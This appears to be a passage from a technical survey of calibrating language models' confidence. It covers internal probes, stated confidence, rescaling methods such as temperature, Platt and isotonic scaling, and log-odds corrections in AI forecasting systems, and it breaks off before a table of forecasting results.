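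The stored value contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10 percent of the variance in stated confidence, and the line-break activation explained another 38 percent. Despite this extra information, stated confidence was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the average log probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

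*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence might reflect an internal state of readiness to commit to an answer, rather than the probability that the answer is right. In four ordinary models and four reasoning models, stated confidence predicted whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

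### Separate directions for correctness and stated confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compared the two signals in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. One prompt asked the model only to solve a problem, and another asked it to rate its confidence that it could solve the problem, without solving it.

For the base version of Qwen, a probe on activations from the first prompt predicted how many of 50 attempts at a question would succeed, and explained up to 55 percent of the variance on new questions. A probe on activations from the second prompt explained up to 85 percent of the variance in stated confidence. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. For these two probes, it was below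 0.04 at every layer.

Values along perpendicular directions can still be correlated, because the numbers in an activation vary together. Miao and Ungar therefore removed the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence. The correctness probe kept between 72 and 96 percent of its explanatory power, depending on the layer, so most of the information it used did not contribute to the stated confidence.

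This does not contradict Kumaran and colleagues' results, because their model rated an answer it had already given, while Miao and Ungar's models rated their chances of solving a problem before attempting it.

A third prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. Using a different method to find the directions, Miao and Ungar got cosines of up to 0.26 with the rating-only prompt and down to −0.63 with the combined one. They call this reversal "reasoning contamination" and attribute it to solving and rating at the same time. But they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and the combined prompt asked for the rating first. Reasoning the model had not yet done could not have caused the reversal, though the request to solve the problem may have.

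Miao and Ungar also used the correctness probe to correct the model's stated confidence, by steering the model on each question towards the confidence that the probe predicted. On competition mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. Each steered confidence is an average of 50 ratings, so the method takes a lot of compute. The paper does not report how well the probe's own predictions would have scored, although anyone who can run the probe could use those predictions directly.

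### Components that raise confidence in a wrong answer

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that make a model state high confidence in wrong answers. They used the tuned 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, which answered a factual question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced wrong answers with correct ones and selected the cases where this lowered the model's confidence. They then measured how much each component contributed to the difference in confidence.

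Most of the important components were MLP blocks in the middle and late layers. Eight of Qwen's top ten components on one set of questions were also in the top ten on the other two sets. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6 percent of the total, removed 74 to 79 percent of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones.

A control experiment with Qwen shows that these components raise confidence in the answer the model itself produced, whether or not the alternative is true. In one case, the model had wrongly given a person's occupation as "architect". The researchers substituted the correct answer, "politician", then the wrong answer "priest", then the irrelevant phrase "board game". Across the selected cases, each kind of substitution reduced the preference for high numbers by a similar amount, between 7.7 and 8.7 on the logit scale.

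That conclusion applies only to the selected cases. For some other wrong answers, inserting the truth raised confidence, and none of the top ten components were in the first set. Stated confidence in these models can therefore respond to correctness, but through different components.

Weakening the top ten components greatly reduced overconfidence. On questions taken from web searches, Qwen's ECE fell from 0.551 to 0.103 and its Brier score from 0.485 to 0.159. But Qwen answered about a fifth of these questions correctly, so stating 20 percent confidence for every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.16. The intervention made Qwen's stated confidence less extreme, but not much more informative than a constant.

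Zhao and colleagues also compared their interventions with Platt scaling of the original stated confidences. Platt scaling had the lower ECE in all four comparisons, including 0.016 versus 0.103 in the case above. It needed labelled answers to half of the questions, but the interventions also had an advantage because the researchers reported the steering strength that worked best on the test questions.

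### Preference for the model's own answers

Zhao and colleagues changed the answer within the model's turn of the conversation, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues kept the answer the same and showed it in either the model's turn or the user's. Models gave more confidence to answers in their own turn, and this difference was larger when they were asked for confidence in words or numbers than when it was measured by the token probability of "true", as described earlier. The table shows how many more points of confidence an answer got on MMLU when it was in the model's turn.

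| How confidence was measured | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of "true" | 16 | 8 |
| Stated percentage | 18 | 11 |
| Category from "very low" to "very high" | 27 | 22 |

The researchers did this for all four options of every question, so the model would not have chosen most of its "own" answers. It gave some wrong options almost no confidence when they came from the user, but up to 60 percent when they appeared to be its own. The model could recognise these answers as wrong, but attributing them to the model raised its confidence anyway. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect, favouring the user's answers.

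Because exactly one option is correct, the four confidences for a question should add up to 100 percent. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, the average total across the open models was between 198 and 315 percent for the model's own answers and between 135 and 243 percent for the user's. A total of 315 percent is an average of 79 percent per option, when only 25 percent of options were correct.

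Dividing each of the four confidences by their total makes them sum to one, but the result may contain little information. Suppose a model gives the options 95, 80, 70 and 70 percent. The 95 percent suggests near certainty, but the model has barely distinguished between the options. After rescaling, the first has a probability of 0.30 and the others between 0.22 and 0.25. If the first is correct, the loss is 1.20 nats, compared with 1.39 for giving all four the same probability.

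### Switching off attention heads

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, tested whether changing a model's components works better than rescaling its output. They used the token probabilities of multiple-choice answers rather than stated confidence. With up to 40 labelled questions per dataset, they grouped predictions by whether they were right and whether their probability was at least 0.5, and estimated which attention heads the model needed to reproduce each group's predictions. They then switched off ten heads in Llama 3.1 8B and eight each in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, choosing heads that either supported confident errors or did not support confident correct answers.

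The table compares this with temperature scaling, which leaves accuracy unchanged. The figures after ± show the spread between runs.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy, temperature scaling | Accuracy, heads off | Cross-entropy, temperature scaling | Cross-entropy, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Gemma | 66.5% | 67.3% | 0.506 ± 0.034 | 0.498 ± 0.014 |
| MMLU, Llama | 60.1% | 61.2% | 0.521 ± 0.014 | 0.517 ± 0.024 |
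| MMLU, Mistral | 59.9% | 61.0% | 0.575 ± 0.013 | 0.565 ± 0.001 |
| Elementary science, Llama | 68.3% | 67.0% | 0.578 ± 0.013 | 0.507 ± 0.009 |
| Medical exam, Llama | 73.6% | 73.1% | 0.560 ± 0.039 | 0.507 ± 0.012 |

The cross-entropy appears to score whether the chosen answer is right, since values this low would be hard to reach over four options at 60 percent accuracy. On MMLU, the gains of 0.004 to 0.01 nats are smaller than the spread between runs of temperature scaling. Llama's accuracy with heads turned off also varied by 6 points between runs, far more than its 1-point gain. The improvement on elementary science is larger and much less likely to be noise.

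The choice of heads matters a great deal. Switching off only the heads that supported confident errors cut Llama's accuracy on MMLU to 20 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so these heads evidently also help the model answer correctly. Switching off randomly chosen heads cut accuracy to 21 percent, but Llama has 1,024 heads, and losing ten at random would be unlikely to lower accuracy that much. The random control probably switched off many more, so it doesn't show whether switching off ten random heads would also have improved calibration.

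### When a useful signal does not reach the stated number

A model's internal signals can be much better than its stated confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B answered 1,000 trivia questions and stated a confidence for each answer. The stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.554, barely above chance. A measure of how spread out the first-token probabilities were had an AUC of 0.701, and the best probe had an AUC of 0.837.

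Confidence signals with similar expected calibration error (ECE) can differ in resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for an internal signal and 0.043 for answer frequencies. These values are too close to rank the signals, but answer frequencies had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence.

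*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal inside a model whose stated forecasts were overconfident, and called the problem "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". That may go too far. A probe learns from labelled examples which parts of an activation predict correctness, while an ordinary model has not been trained that way to state its confidence, so some of the probe's advantage comes from the labels.

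The best repair depends on what the user has access to. A user with the model's weights and some labelled answers can ignore the stated number and use a probe or the token probabilities instead. Further training can also improve the stated number. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that such training lowered the cross-entropy of Llama 3 8B's stated confidence from 4.99 to 0.50 nats, and attributes this to a sharper conversion of internal information into confidence in the late layers. A user who sees only the text can sample repeated answers or rescale the stated numbers. But Gemma 3 4B stated close to the maximum confidence for 97.7 percent of its answers, and rescaling can do little more than replace those numbers with the model's average accuracy.

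## Rescaling probabilities that a model has written as text

A user who sees only a model's text can still recalibrate the probabilities in it. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, recalibrated whole distributions instead of single confidences. Their prompt told the model to choose a label, consider its confidence in that choice, and write out only a probability for every allowed label. For a message from someone who felt sad but expected to get over it, the answer was 0.8 for sadness, 0.05 each for joy, love, anger and fear, and 0 for surprise. Cross-entropy over several classes requires such a list, because a confidence of 0.8 in "sadness" doesn't specify how the remaining 0.2 is divided among the other labels.

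The models did not always write valid distributions. The probabilities from Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet summed to one in over 95 percent of cases on tasks with two and six labels. Those from Mixtral 8x7B did so in about 75 percent of cases with two labels and 58 percent with 60.

### Applying softmax twice

Temperature scaling, as programs usually implement it, takes logits, divides them by a temperature T and applies softmax. If a user passes it stated probabilities p instead, it computes

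qᵢ = exp(pᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/T)

Suppose the model is certain, so one class has a probability of 1 and the other K − 1 classes have 0. With T = 1, the numerator for the chosen class is exp(1) = e, or 2.718, and each of the other classes adds exp(0) = 1 to the denominator:

q = e / (e + K − 1)

Wang and colleagues use the term re-softmaxing for applying a softmax to probabilities as if they were logits. Two logits can differ by any amount, but two probabilities differ by at most 1, so at T = 1 no class can come out more than 2.718 times as probable as another. A class that the model gave a probability of 1 therefore comes out at 2.718/3.718 = 0.73 with two classes, 2.718/5.718 = 0.48 with four and 0.04 with 60.

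The repair is to take logarithms first. If softmax produced the probabilities from logits z, then ln pᵢ is zᵢ minus a constant that is the same for every class, and the second softmax cancels that constant. Mattei and Loureiro prove that scaling the log probabilities therefore gives exactly the same result as scaling the original logits. Numbers written as text have no such logits behind them, but the formula still works. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales:

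qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1 this leaves a valid distribution unchanged and makes an invalid one sum to one. Here are both routes for an invented news article:

| | Business | Technology | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Logarithms first, T = 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Logarithms first, T = 2 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Softmax directly, T = 1 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
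| Softmax directly, T = 0.335 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

At T = 2, the first route takes the square roots 0.894, 0.387 and 0.224, which sum to 1.505, so "Business" gets 0.894/1.505 = 0.59. At T = 1, the second route takes exp(0.80) = 2.226, exp(0.15) = 1.162 and exp(0.05) = 1.051, which sum to 4.439, so "Business" gets 2.226/4.439 = 0.50.

A low temperature can undo the shrinkage, as the last row shows, but it distorts the other classes. The model gave "Technology" three times the probability of "World", and the direct route reduces that ratio to about 1.3. If the stated probabilities are already calibrated, the direct route cannot return them at any temperature. The fitted temperature also loses its usual meaning. For Claude 2 on film reviews, it was 1.12 with logarithms, which indicates slight overconfidence, and 0.30 without them, which would normally indicate severe underconfidence.

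### Stated zeros

The logarithm of zero is undefined, and with 60 labels a model writes many zeros. Wang and colleagues' program adds 10⁻⁹ to every probability, which turns a stated zero into a log probability of −20.7. If one item in twenty has a zero for its true class, those items add about 1 nat to the average cross-entropy at a temperature of 1. The offset also affects the fitted temperature. A temperature of 1.5 reduces the loss on each of those items from about 20.7 to 13.8 nats, so minimising cross-entropy may give a high temperature mainly because of the zeros, even if the model's other probabilities need little correction.

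### Results with and without logarithms

Wang and colleagues used IMDB film reviews labelled positive or negative, short messages labelled by emotion (six classes), and voice-assistant requests labelled by intent (60 classes). They fitted each temperature on 2,000 to 5,000 labelled items. The table gives the cross-entropy in nats. The two scaled columns cover the items for which all three models gave usable answers. The first column covers each model's own usable answers, a nearly identical set.

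| Dataset and model | Accuracy | As stated | Scaled, logarithms first | Scaled, softmax directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Claude 2 | 93.5% | 0.260 | 0.244 | 0.224 |
| Reviews, Claude 3 | 94.2% | 0.200 | 0.184 | 0.175 |
| Reviews, Mixtral | 93.2% | 0.334 | 0.276 | 0.213 |
| Emotions, Claude 2 | 55.0% | 1.505 | 1.450 | 1.330 |
| Emotions, Claude 3 | 54.1% | 2.106 | 2.240 | 1.319 |
| Emotions, Mixtral | 51.5% | 2.637 | 1.980 | 1.354 |
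| Intents, Claude 2 | 74.0% | 3.205 | 2.285 | 1.539 |
| Intents, Claude 3 | 79.7% | 2.762 | 1.830 | 1.185 |
| Intents, Mixtral | 68.9% | 3.374 | 2.460 | 1.738 |

Scaling with logarithms lowered the cross-entropy in eight of the nine cases. The exception was Claude 3 on emotions, where cross-entropy was already above the 1.79 nats from giving all six emotions equal probability, and rose further. A temperature fitted to minimize cross-entropy should not raise it on similar data, since T = 1 would leave the probabilities unchanged. Wang and colleagues say they fitted temperatures by either cross-entropy or ECE. They probably used ECE here, since it fell by about half.

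The procedure without logarithms, which Wang and colleagues reject as incorrect, has the lower cross-entropy in every row. They acknowledge that it also gives slightly lower calibration errors. Their objection is weak, because a proper score on new items is a fair test of any procedure, however odd its derivation. A more likely explanation for the gap is how the two procedures treat zeros. For Claude 3 on emotions, a stated zero for the true class can produce a loss of about 24 nats with logarithms and at most 4.6 without them. If about 5 percent of the messages had such a zero, that would account for the whole gap of 0.92 nats. Omitting the logarithms in effect sets a generous floor on the probabilities, so a fairer comparison would give the logarithmic procedure one too, such as 0.01 in place of 10⁻⁹.

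### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Temperature and Platt scaling assume a particular curve between the stated and the corrected probability, but two older methods, histogram binning and isotonic regression, do not. Histogram binning divides the scale into fixed intervals and replaces every stated probability in an interval with the share of correct answers there. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error on the labelled data. It starts with a separate step for each stated value and merges neighbouring steps whenever the one for the higher value has a lower share of correct answers, repeating until the steps never go down. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes isotonic regression as histogram binning that learns its bins from the data.

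Suppose a model answers 500 questions and uses only five confidence values. The binning column uses intervals that end at 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share correct | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 190 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

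Isotonic regression merges 0.7 and 0.8 because the answers at 0.8 were right less often than those at 0.7. Binning also merges 0.9 and 1.0, which loses a real difference in accuracy. Neither method needs the logarithm of a stated 0 or 1, since both use the stated values only to sort the answers. But both can create new zeros and ones, for example when a step contains only five answers, all of them right.

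Recalibration methods that assume less about the calibration curve need more labels. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* compared several methods on the numeric outputs of the Laya model, fitting a separate map for each type of question. Temperature scaling was close to its lowest ECE with 10 labelled items per type. Platt scaling needed about 20 to reach a similarly low ECE, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. With 320, Platt scaling had the lowest ECE. The test items were synthetic and another language model had labelled them, so these counts are only a rough guide.

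### What rescaling cannot separate

The stated confidences in the table have infinite cross-entropy because 38 of the answers given 100 percent are wrong. Binning lowers it to 0.590 nats and isotonic regression to 0.585. Always reporting the overall accuracy of 70 percent would give 0.609, so nearly all of the improvement comes from correcting the scale. Replacing each stated value with the fraction of its answers that are correct gives 0.583, the lowest cross-entropy that any function of the stated value can reach on these answers. Such a function must assign the same probability to all 200 answers marked 0.9, although only 140 of them are right.

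Models tend to state a few round numbers, which limits what recalibration can do. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had Gemma 2 2B answer 10,705 questions, mostly about a passage in the prompt. It stated eight different confidence values in total, but nearly always gave the same one. Its ECE was only 0.07, but after Platt scaling its Brier score was 0.15, compared with 0.16 for a constant prediction. *TASR* (2026), which studies when a model that is searching for documents should stop and answer, reports a more extreme case in which a Qwen model gave every question the same confidence rating by the fourth round of searching, so any recalibration map would output a constant.

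Wang and colleagues found that Claude 3 mostly wrote one of the eleven values 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.0. When they asked for two decimals on the film reviews, it spread its probabilities more widely, which made it easier to set a threshold between cases. The probabilities were no better overall, since the cross-entropy after scaling was 0.187 nats with two decimals and 0.184 without them.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) compares how Platt scaling and isotonic regression affect the ranking of answers by confidence. Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps every distinct value and leaves the AUC unchanged. Across eleven small models and two question sets, isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct confidence values from 20.2 to 5.3. In the worst cases it left only one value, so the user could no longer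 use confidence to choose which answers to check first.

When a model states only its confidence in its own answer, temperature scaling also cannot move that probability across 0.5. Qwen2.5 0.5B was right on 22 percent of TruthfulQA questions but stated high confidence throughout. The best temperature reduced its ECE from 0.63 to 0.28, close to the theoretical minimum of 0.276 for this method, while Platt scaling, which can also shift the log-odds, reduced it to 0.06. Because the model's confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, temperature scaling could lower its cross-entropy only to about 0.69 nats, whereas always reporting 22 percent would give 0.53.

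Additional information can break ties between answers with the same stated confidence. A full distribution can help because two answers with a top probability of 0.8 may divide the remainder differently. Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers that top probability to 0.67 for (0.8, 0.2, 0) and to 0.59 for (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The circumstances of the question can also help. In the *TASR* experiments, answers with a rating of 5 were right 44 percent of the time after the first round of searching and 64 percent after the fifth, so the same rating should map to different probabilities in different rounds. But separate maps need more labels. Across 18 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, fitting one isotonic map per round gave a slightly worse Brier score than fitting a single map, 0.195 against 0.192.

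### Training a separate model to estimate confidence

A developer can collect a model's answers, mark each as right or wrong, and train a second model to predict the mark. The second model can use the wording of the question and the answer, which a function that only rescales the stated probability ignores. This method doesn't require access to the first model's weights or token probabilities.

Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, trained small models based on BERT, an older text-processing network, to estimate how likely answers from 12 language models were to be correct. For Gemma 2 27B on one set of factual questions, the small models' Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.22 with a prompt that also asked for a stated confidence. The stated confidence scored 0.47, and the probability of the whole written answer scored 0.29 after Platt scaling. The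 Platt-scaled score is a poor baseline. Platt scaling can output a constant by setting its slope to zero, and a constant of 0.5 scores 0.25, so a score of 0.29 suggests that the fit went wrong. Xia and colleagues also rescaled stated confidence with a temperature, but they report only the resulting ECE, not the Brier score.

In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) report both measures for rescaled stated confidence. For comparison, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on answers that seven language models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, gave to 20 question sets, some with images. The table shows the results on 1,953 answers to new questions from the same sets.

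| | AUC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated, Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| Stated, isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| Separate model | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

The separate model has a clearly better Brier score, although its ECE is about twelve times that of isotonic regression. Recalibrating it would lower its Brier score further, by at least the square of its ECE, or about 0.01. Isotonic regression raised the AUC slightly, which is possible even though it only merges values, because merging can turn wrongly ordered pairs into ties.

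Part of this advantage comes from information that the rescaled numbers lacked. Adding the names of the question set and the answering model to the separate model's input raised its AUC from 0.813 to 0.863. Rescaling stated confidence separately for each question set and model would have given some of the same benefit. But the separate model also responds to the answer itself. On 397 questions that some of the language models got right and others got wrong, it still tended to rank the right answers higher.

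Alves and Vermeersch make a stricter comparison by applying Platt scaling to every method. Their separate models, trained on about 75,000 marked answers, had a Brier score of 0.10, against 0.15 for stated confidence. Before scaling, the separate models scored between 0.17 and 0.20, worse than a constant prediction, because their training had made them underconfident. The average token probability of the answer also scored 0.10 after scaling, with only two fitted numbers. A probe on Gemma's last layer scored 0.09. These results come from one small model, but they suggest that a separate model is most useful when the provider hides the token probabilities.

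A separate model also needs new labels when the task or the answering model changes. On six other question sets, the AUC of Alves and Vermeersch's separate models fell from 0.80 to 0.73, the same as for token probability. The model that Hayes and colleagues trained still ranked answers well for four open models it had not seen, with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.83, but its ECE was 0.21 to 0.30. Platt scaling on 100 labelled answers from each open model lowered the ECE to 0.07 to 0.08.

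## Forecasting world events: probabilities too close to 50 percent

Most of the corrections described so far pull probabilities towards the middle because the models were overconfident. Some developers of forecasting systems report that their models are underconfident, and push probabilities away from 50 percent. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system from a research lab at the investment firm Bridgewater that answers yes-or-no questions about future events. They write that language models "hedge too much and are too cautious".

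Ten copies of OpenAI's o3 search the news independently, and each writes a probability. A supervising model then looks for disagreements among the ten and runs more searches to settle them. The supervisor's new forecast replaces the average of the ten only when the supervisor is highly confident in the change. A final step multiplies the log-odds of the result by a fixed number.

The main test used 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and others from data series such as share prices and temperatures. The benchmark also includes forecasts from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

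### Why a model might hedge

Alur and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning from human feedback causes models to forecast probabilities too close to 50 percent. They write that models often forecast 0.6 for an event with a true probability of 0.85, and 0.95 for an event that is certain to happen. Nobody can observe the true probability of a single event, so these figures are illustrations rather than measurements.

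In one of the report's two examples of o3's reasoning, the question was whether a corporate bond index would be higher a month later. The index had risen in about 61 percent of past months, and o3 lowered its first estimate from 0.62 to 0.60. The index did rise, but this is weak evidence of hedging, because 0.60 is a sensible forecast for someone who knows little beyond that base rate.

The other question was whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, from which o3 calculated a 0.13 percent chance that it would fall in any given week, or about 0.6 percent over the month. It still lowered its forecast from 98 to 97 percent to allow for unknowns, including a faulty Wikipedia update. This looks more like hedging, although the Paris Olympics took place during that month and made a new record more likely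 than usual.

The report does not compare a model before and after the training to which it attributes the hedging. In the census and MMLU tests above, such training usually moved token probabilities toward the extremes, and the hedged probabilities came from base models. Stated probabilities could behave differently, since human raters see the wording and may prefer caution. Changing the prompt did little to reduce the hedging.

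### How averaging adds to the caution

Averaging can make a forecast too cautious even if no individual forecast is. Suppose two forecasters start at 50 percent, find independent pieces of evidence, and each arrive at 70 percent. Their average is also 70 percent, but someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the two odds of 7 to 3 and get 49 to 9, or about 84 percent.

Combining forecasts based on independent evidence means adding their log-odds, which is the same as averaging the log-odds and multiplying by the number of forecasters. If all the forecasters had found the same evidence, the right multiplier would be 1. Ten runs of one model share much of their evidence, so the right multiplier should be well below 10, but it can still be above 1.

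Taking the ordinary average also loses some confidence when the forecasts differ. The average of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70 is 0.86, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 0.93. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) combines five runs by averaging log-odds, but the gain over an ordinary average was too small to distinguish from chance.

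Averaging still helps because errors in separate runs partly cancel. In the AIA Forecaster tests, a single forecast had a Brier score of 0.1182 and the average of ten had 0.1140.

### Multiplying the log-odds by the square root of 3

In the final step, Alur and colleagues apply temperature scaling with a multiplier chosen in advance, √3 (about 1.73). A forecast of 0.7 has log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. Multiplying by 1.73 gives 1.468, which converts back to 0.81. They call the step Platt scaling, although it has no shift. The multiplier comes from theoretical work by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden on combining experts' forecasts, so the correction doesn't have to be fitted to the benchmark.

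Correcting the forecasts with a multiplier of √3 lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Fitting the correction to the benchmark's other questions gave a slightly better score of 0.1071, while fitting it to an older question set gave 0.1104. The published score of the full system, which includes a supervisor, is also 0.1076. The supervisor's forecasts scored 0.1125 before any scaling, so the multiplier may account for only 0.0049 of the 0.0064 improvement.

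Forecasts between 0.6 and 0.8 improved most, followed by those between 0.2 and 0.4. The correction barely changes forecasts near 0.5, moving 0.51 only to 0.517. Near 0 and 1, a correct forecast already has a Brier score close to zero, so the correction can improve it only slightly. The report's example of the benefit is a forecast that moves from 0.497 to 0.381, but correction by √3 would move it only to 0.495.

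The superforecasters' median forecasts also improved when moved further from 50 percent, with a best multiplier of 1.72. Because this adjustment helps human forecasts too, a model's need for it is not by itself evidence that reinforcement learning is the cause. The best multiplier for the AIA Forecaster was higher, at 2.27, so the model itself may also be hedging somewhat.

### What the push costs when a forecast is wrong

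The table shows how multiplying the log-odds by √3 changes the score of a single forecast. The last column gives the share of such forecasts that must come true for the multiplication to lower the average cross-entropy.

| Before | After | Nats saved if right | Nats added if wrong | Brier score added if wrong | Share that must come true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.669 | 0.108 | 0.188 | 0.087 | 63.5% |
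| 0.70 | 0.813 | 0.149 | 0.471 | 0.170 | 75.9% |
| 0.80 | 0.917 | 0.136 | 0.878 | 0.201 | 86.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.978 | 0.083 | 1.525 | 0.147 | 94.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.010 | 3.354 | 0.019 | 99.7% |

A wrong forecast of 0.7 has a log loss of 1.20 nats before the push and 1.67 after it. For forecasts in this range, the push improves the Brier score if more than 75.6 percent of them come true, which is close to the threshold for log loss. The two scores differ more for forecasts near 0 or 1. For a wrong forecast of 0.99, the push adds 3.35 nats to the log loss but only 0.019 to the Brier score, which was already near its maximum of 1.

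Alur and colleagues report only Brier scores. In a set of 498 forecasts, a single error at 0.99 would add 0.0067 nats to the average cross-entropy and 0.00004 to the average Brier score. A few such errors could cancel the cross-entropy gains on other forecasts, so cross-entropy may not have improved even though the Brier score did.

### A later system that the same factor made worse

A year later, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), from the same lab, tested the multiplier on a different system in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. GPT-5.1 searched the web and forecast 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 worsened the Brier score slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The paper does not test whether this change could be chance, but the results show no sign of the earlier benefit.

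One difference is that these forecasts came from single runs. The paper once describes them as averages, but the starting score of 0.1517 belongs to single runs, and the average of ten runs scored 0.1417. The expected Brier score of a single run equals that of the average plus the variance between runs. The variance was therefore about 0.01, so a run typically differed from the average for its question by about 10 percentage points. This noise is often part of the reason a forecast is near 0 or 1, and pushing forecasts away from 50 percent enlarges it. Yuan and colleagues do not report the effect of applying √3 to the ten-run average, which would show whether averaging explains the different results.

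The prompt warned GPT-5.1 that its score would penalise overconfidence. If anything, that should have made the model hedge more, and so made it more useful to push its probabilities away from 50 percent.

Many of the errors had causes other than caution. When GPT-5.1 forecast both an event and its opposite, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by a root mean square of about 22 percentage points, and the multiplier raised this to 27. For example, forecasts of 0.7 and 0.5 add up to 1.2, but the multiplier changes them to 0.81 and 0.5, which add up to 1.31. Moving every probability towards zero improved the Brier score slightly, to 0.1498. This suggests that the forecasts were somewhat too high, which a symmetrical push away from 50 percent cannot correct.

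The paper's own method uses a second model that reads the reasoning behind several related forecasts and revises them together. This lowered the Brier score to 0.1375, but only to 0.1476 without the reasoning. The reasoning evidently contains information about errors that a correction based only on the probability cannot use.

### A separate shift for each source of questions

ForecastBench draws on nine sources, and their base rates differ greatly. In Murphy's count, almost none of the Wikipedia questions about vaccines resolved "yes", compared with 99 percent of those about swimming records and 56 percent of those about temperatures. Applying one correction to every question can worsen forecasts that were rightly extreme. For example, a log-odds multiplier of 0.7, chosen to correct overconfidence on market questions, would change a justified forecast of 0.01 on a vaccine question to 0.04.

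Murphy therefore adds a shift for each source. With z for the log-odds of the forecast and s for the source,

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b + δₛ)))

All sources share a and b, and each has its own δₛ. The fit minimises cross-entropy plus a penalty on the squared shifts, so a source gets a large shift only if the data from its questions clearly support one. In the example, a total shift of −1.38 would keep the forecast at 0.01.

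The benefit depended heavily on the system. One version of Gemini 3.1 Pro had no search tools and received market prices and base rates in its prompt. On the questions from data series, its Brier score was 0.231 without recalibration, 0.228 with one correction for all sources and 0.186 with separate shifts. Murphy's full system searches the web and keeps a running summary of the evidence. With the same prices and base rates, it scored 0.145, 0.144 and 0.141, differences that could be chance. (These scores are conversions from the index that the paper reports.)

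Murphy writes that separate shifts beat a single correction in every setting, but for the full system they tied overall in one setting and did marginally worse in another. A single correction did not measurably harm the full system, and it helped slightly on market questions. The evidence for separate shifts is stronger for a weak forecaster that leans on base rates than it is in general.

Murphy describes the system as overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on temperatures. If that means its probabilities are too extreme for Polymarket and too close to 50 percent for temperatures, a separate shift for each source cannot fully correct both, because the sources share one multiplier.

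Separate corrections need enough resolved questions from each source. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) address this in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, where they combine language models' forecasts with those of markets, crowds and statistical models. They fit one set of weights for all questions and another for each source. For a source with n resolved questions, the source's own weights get a share of n/(n + 50), and the common weights get the rest. Across 4,974 questions, the combination had a Brier score 3.35 percent lower than that of the recalibrated outside forecasts, although the best language model alone scored 25 percent worse than those forecasts. Source-specific weights contributed only a small part of the gain.

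### The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator

In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) found that models' stated forecasts were overconfident. They collected questions from Polymarket and the forecasting site Metaculus, and tested on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The table gives their results for Claude Sonnet 4. The last row is calculated from the share of test questions with the answer "yes", which was 17 percent.

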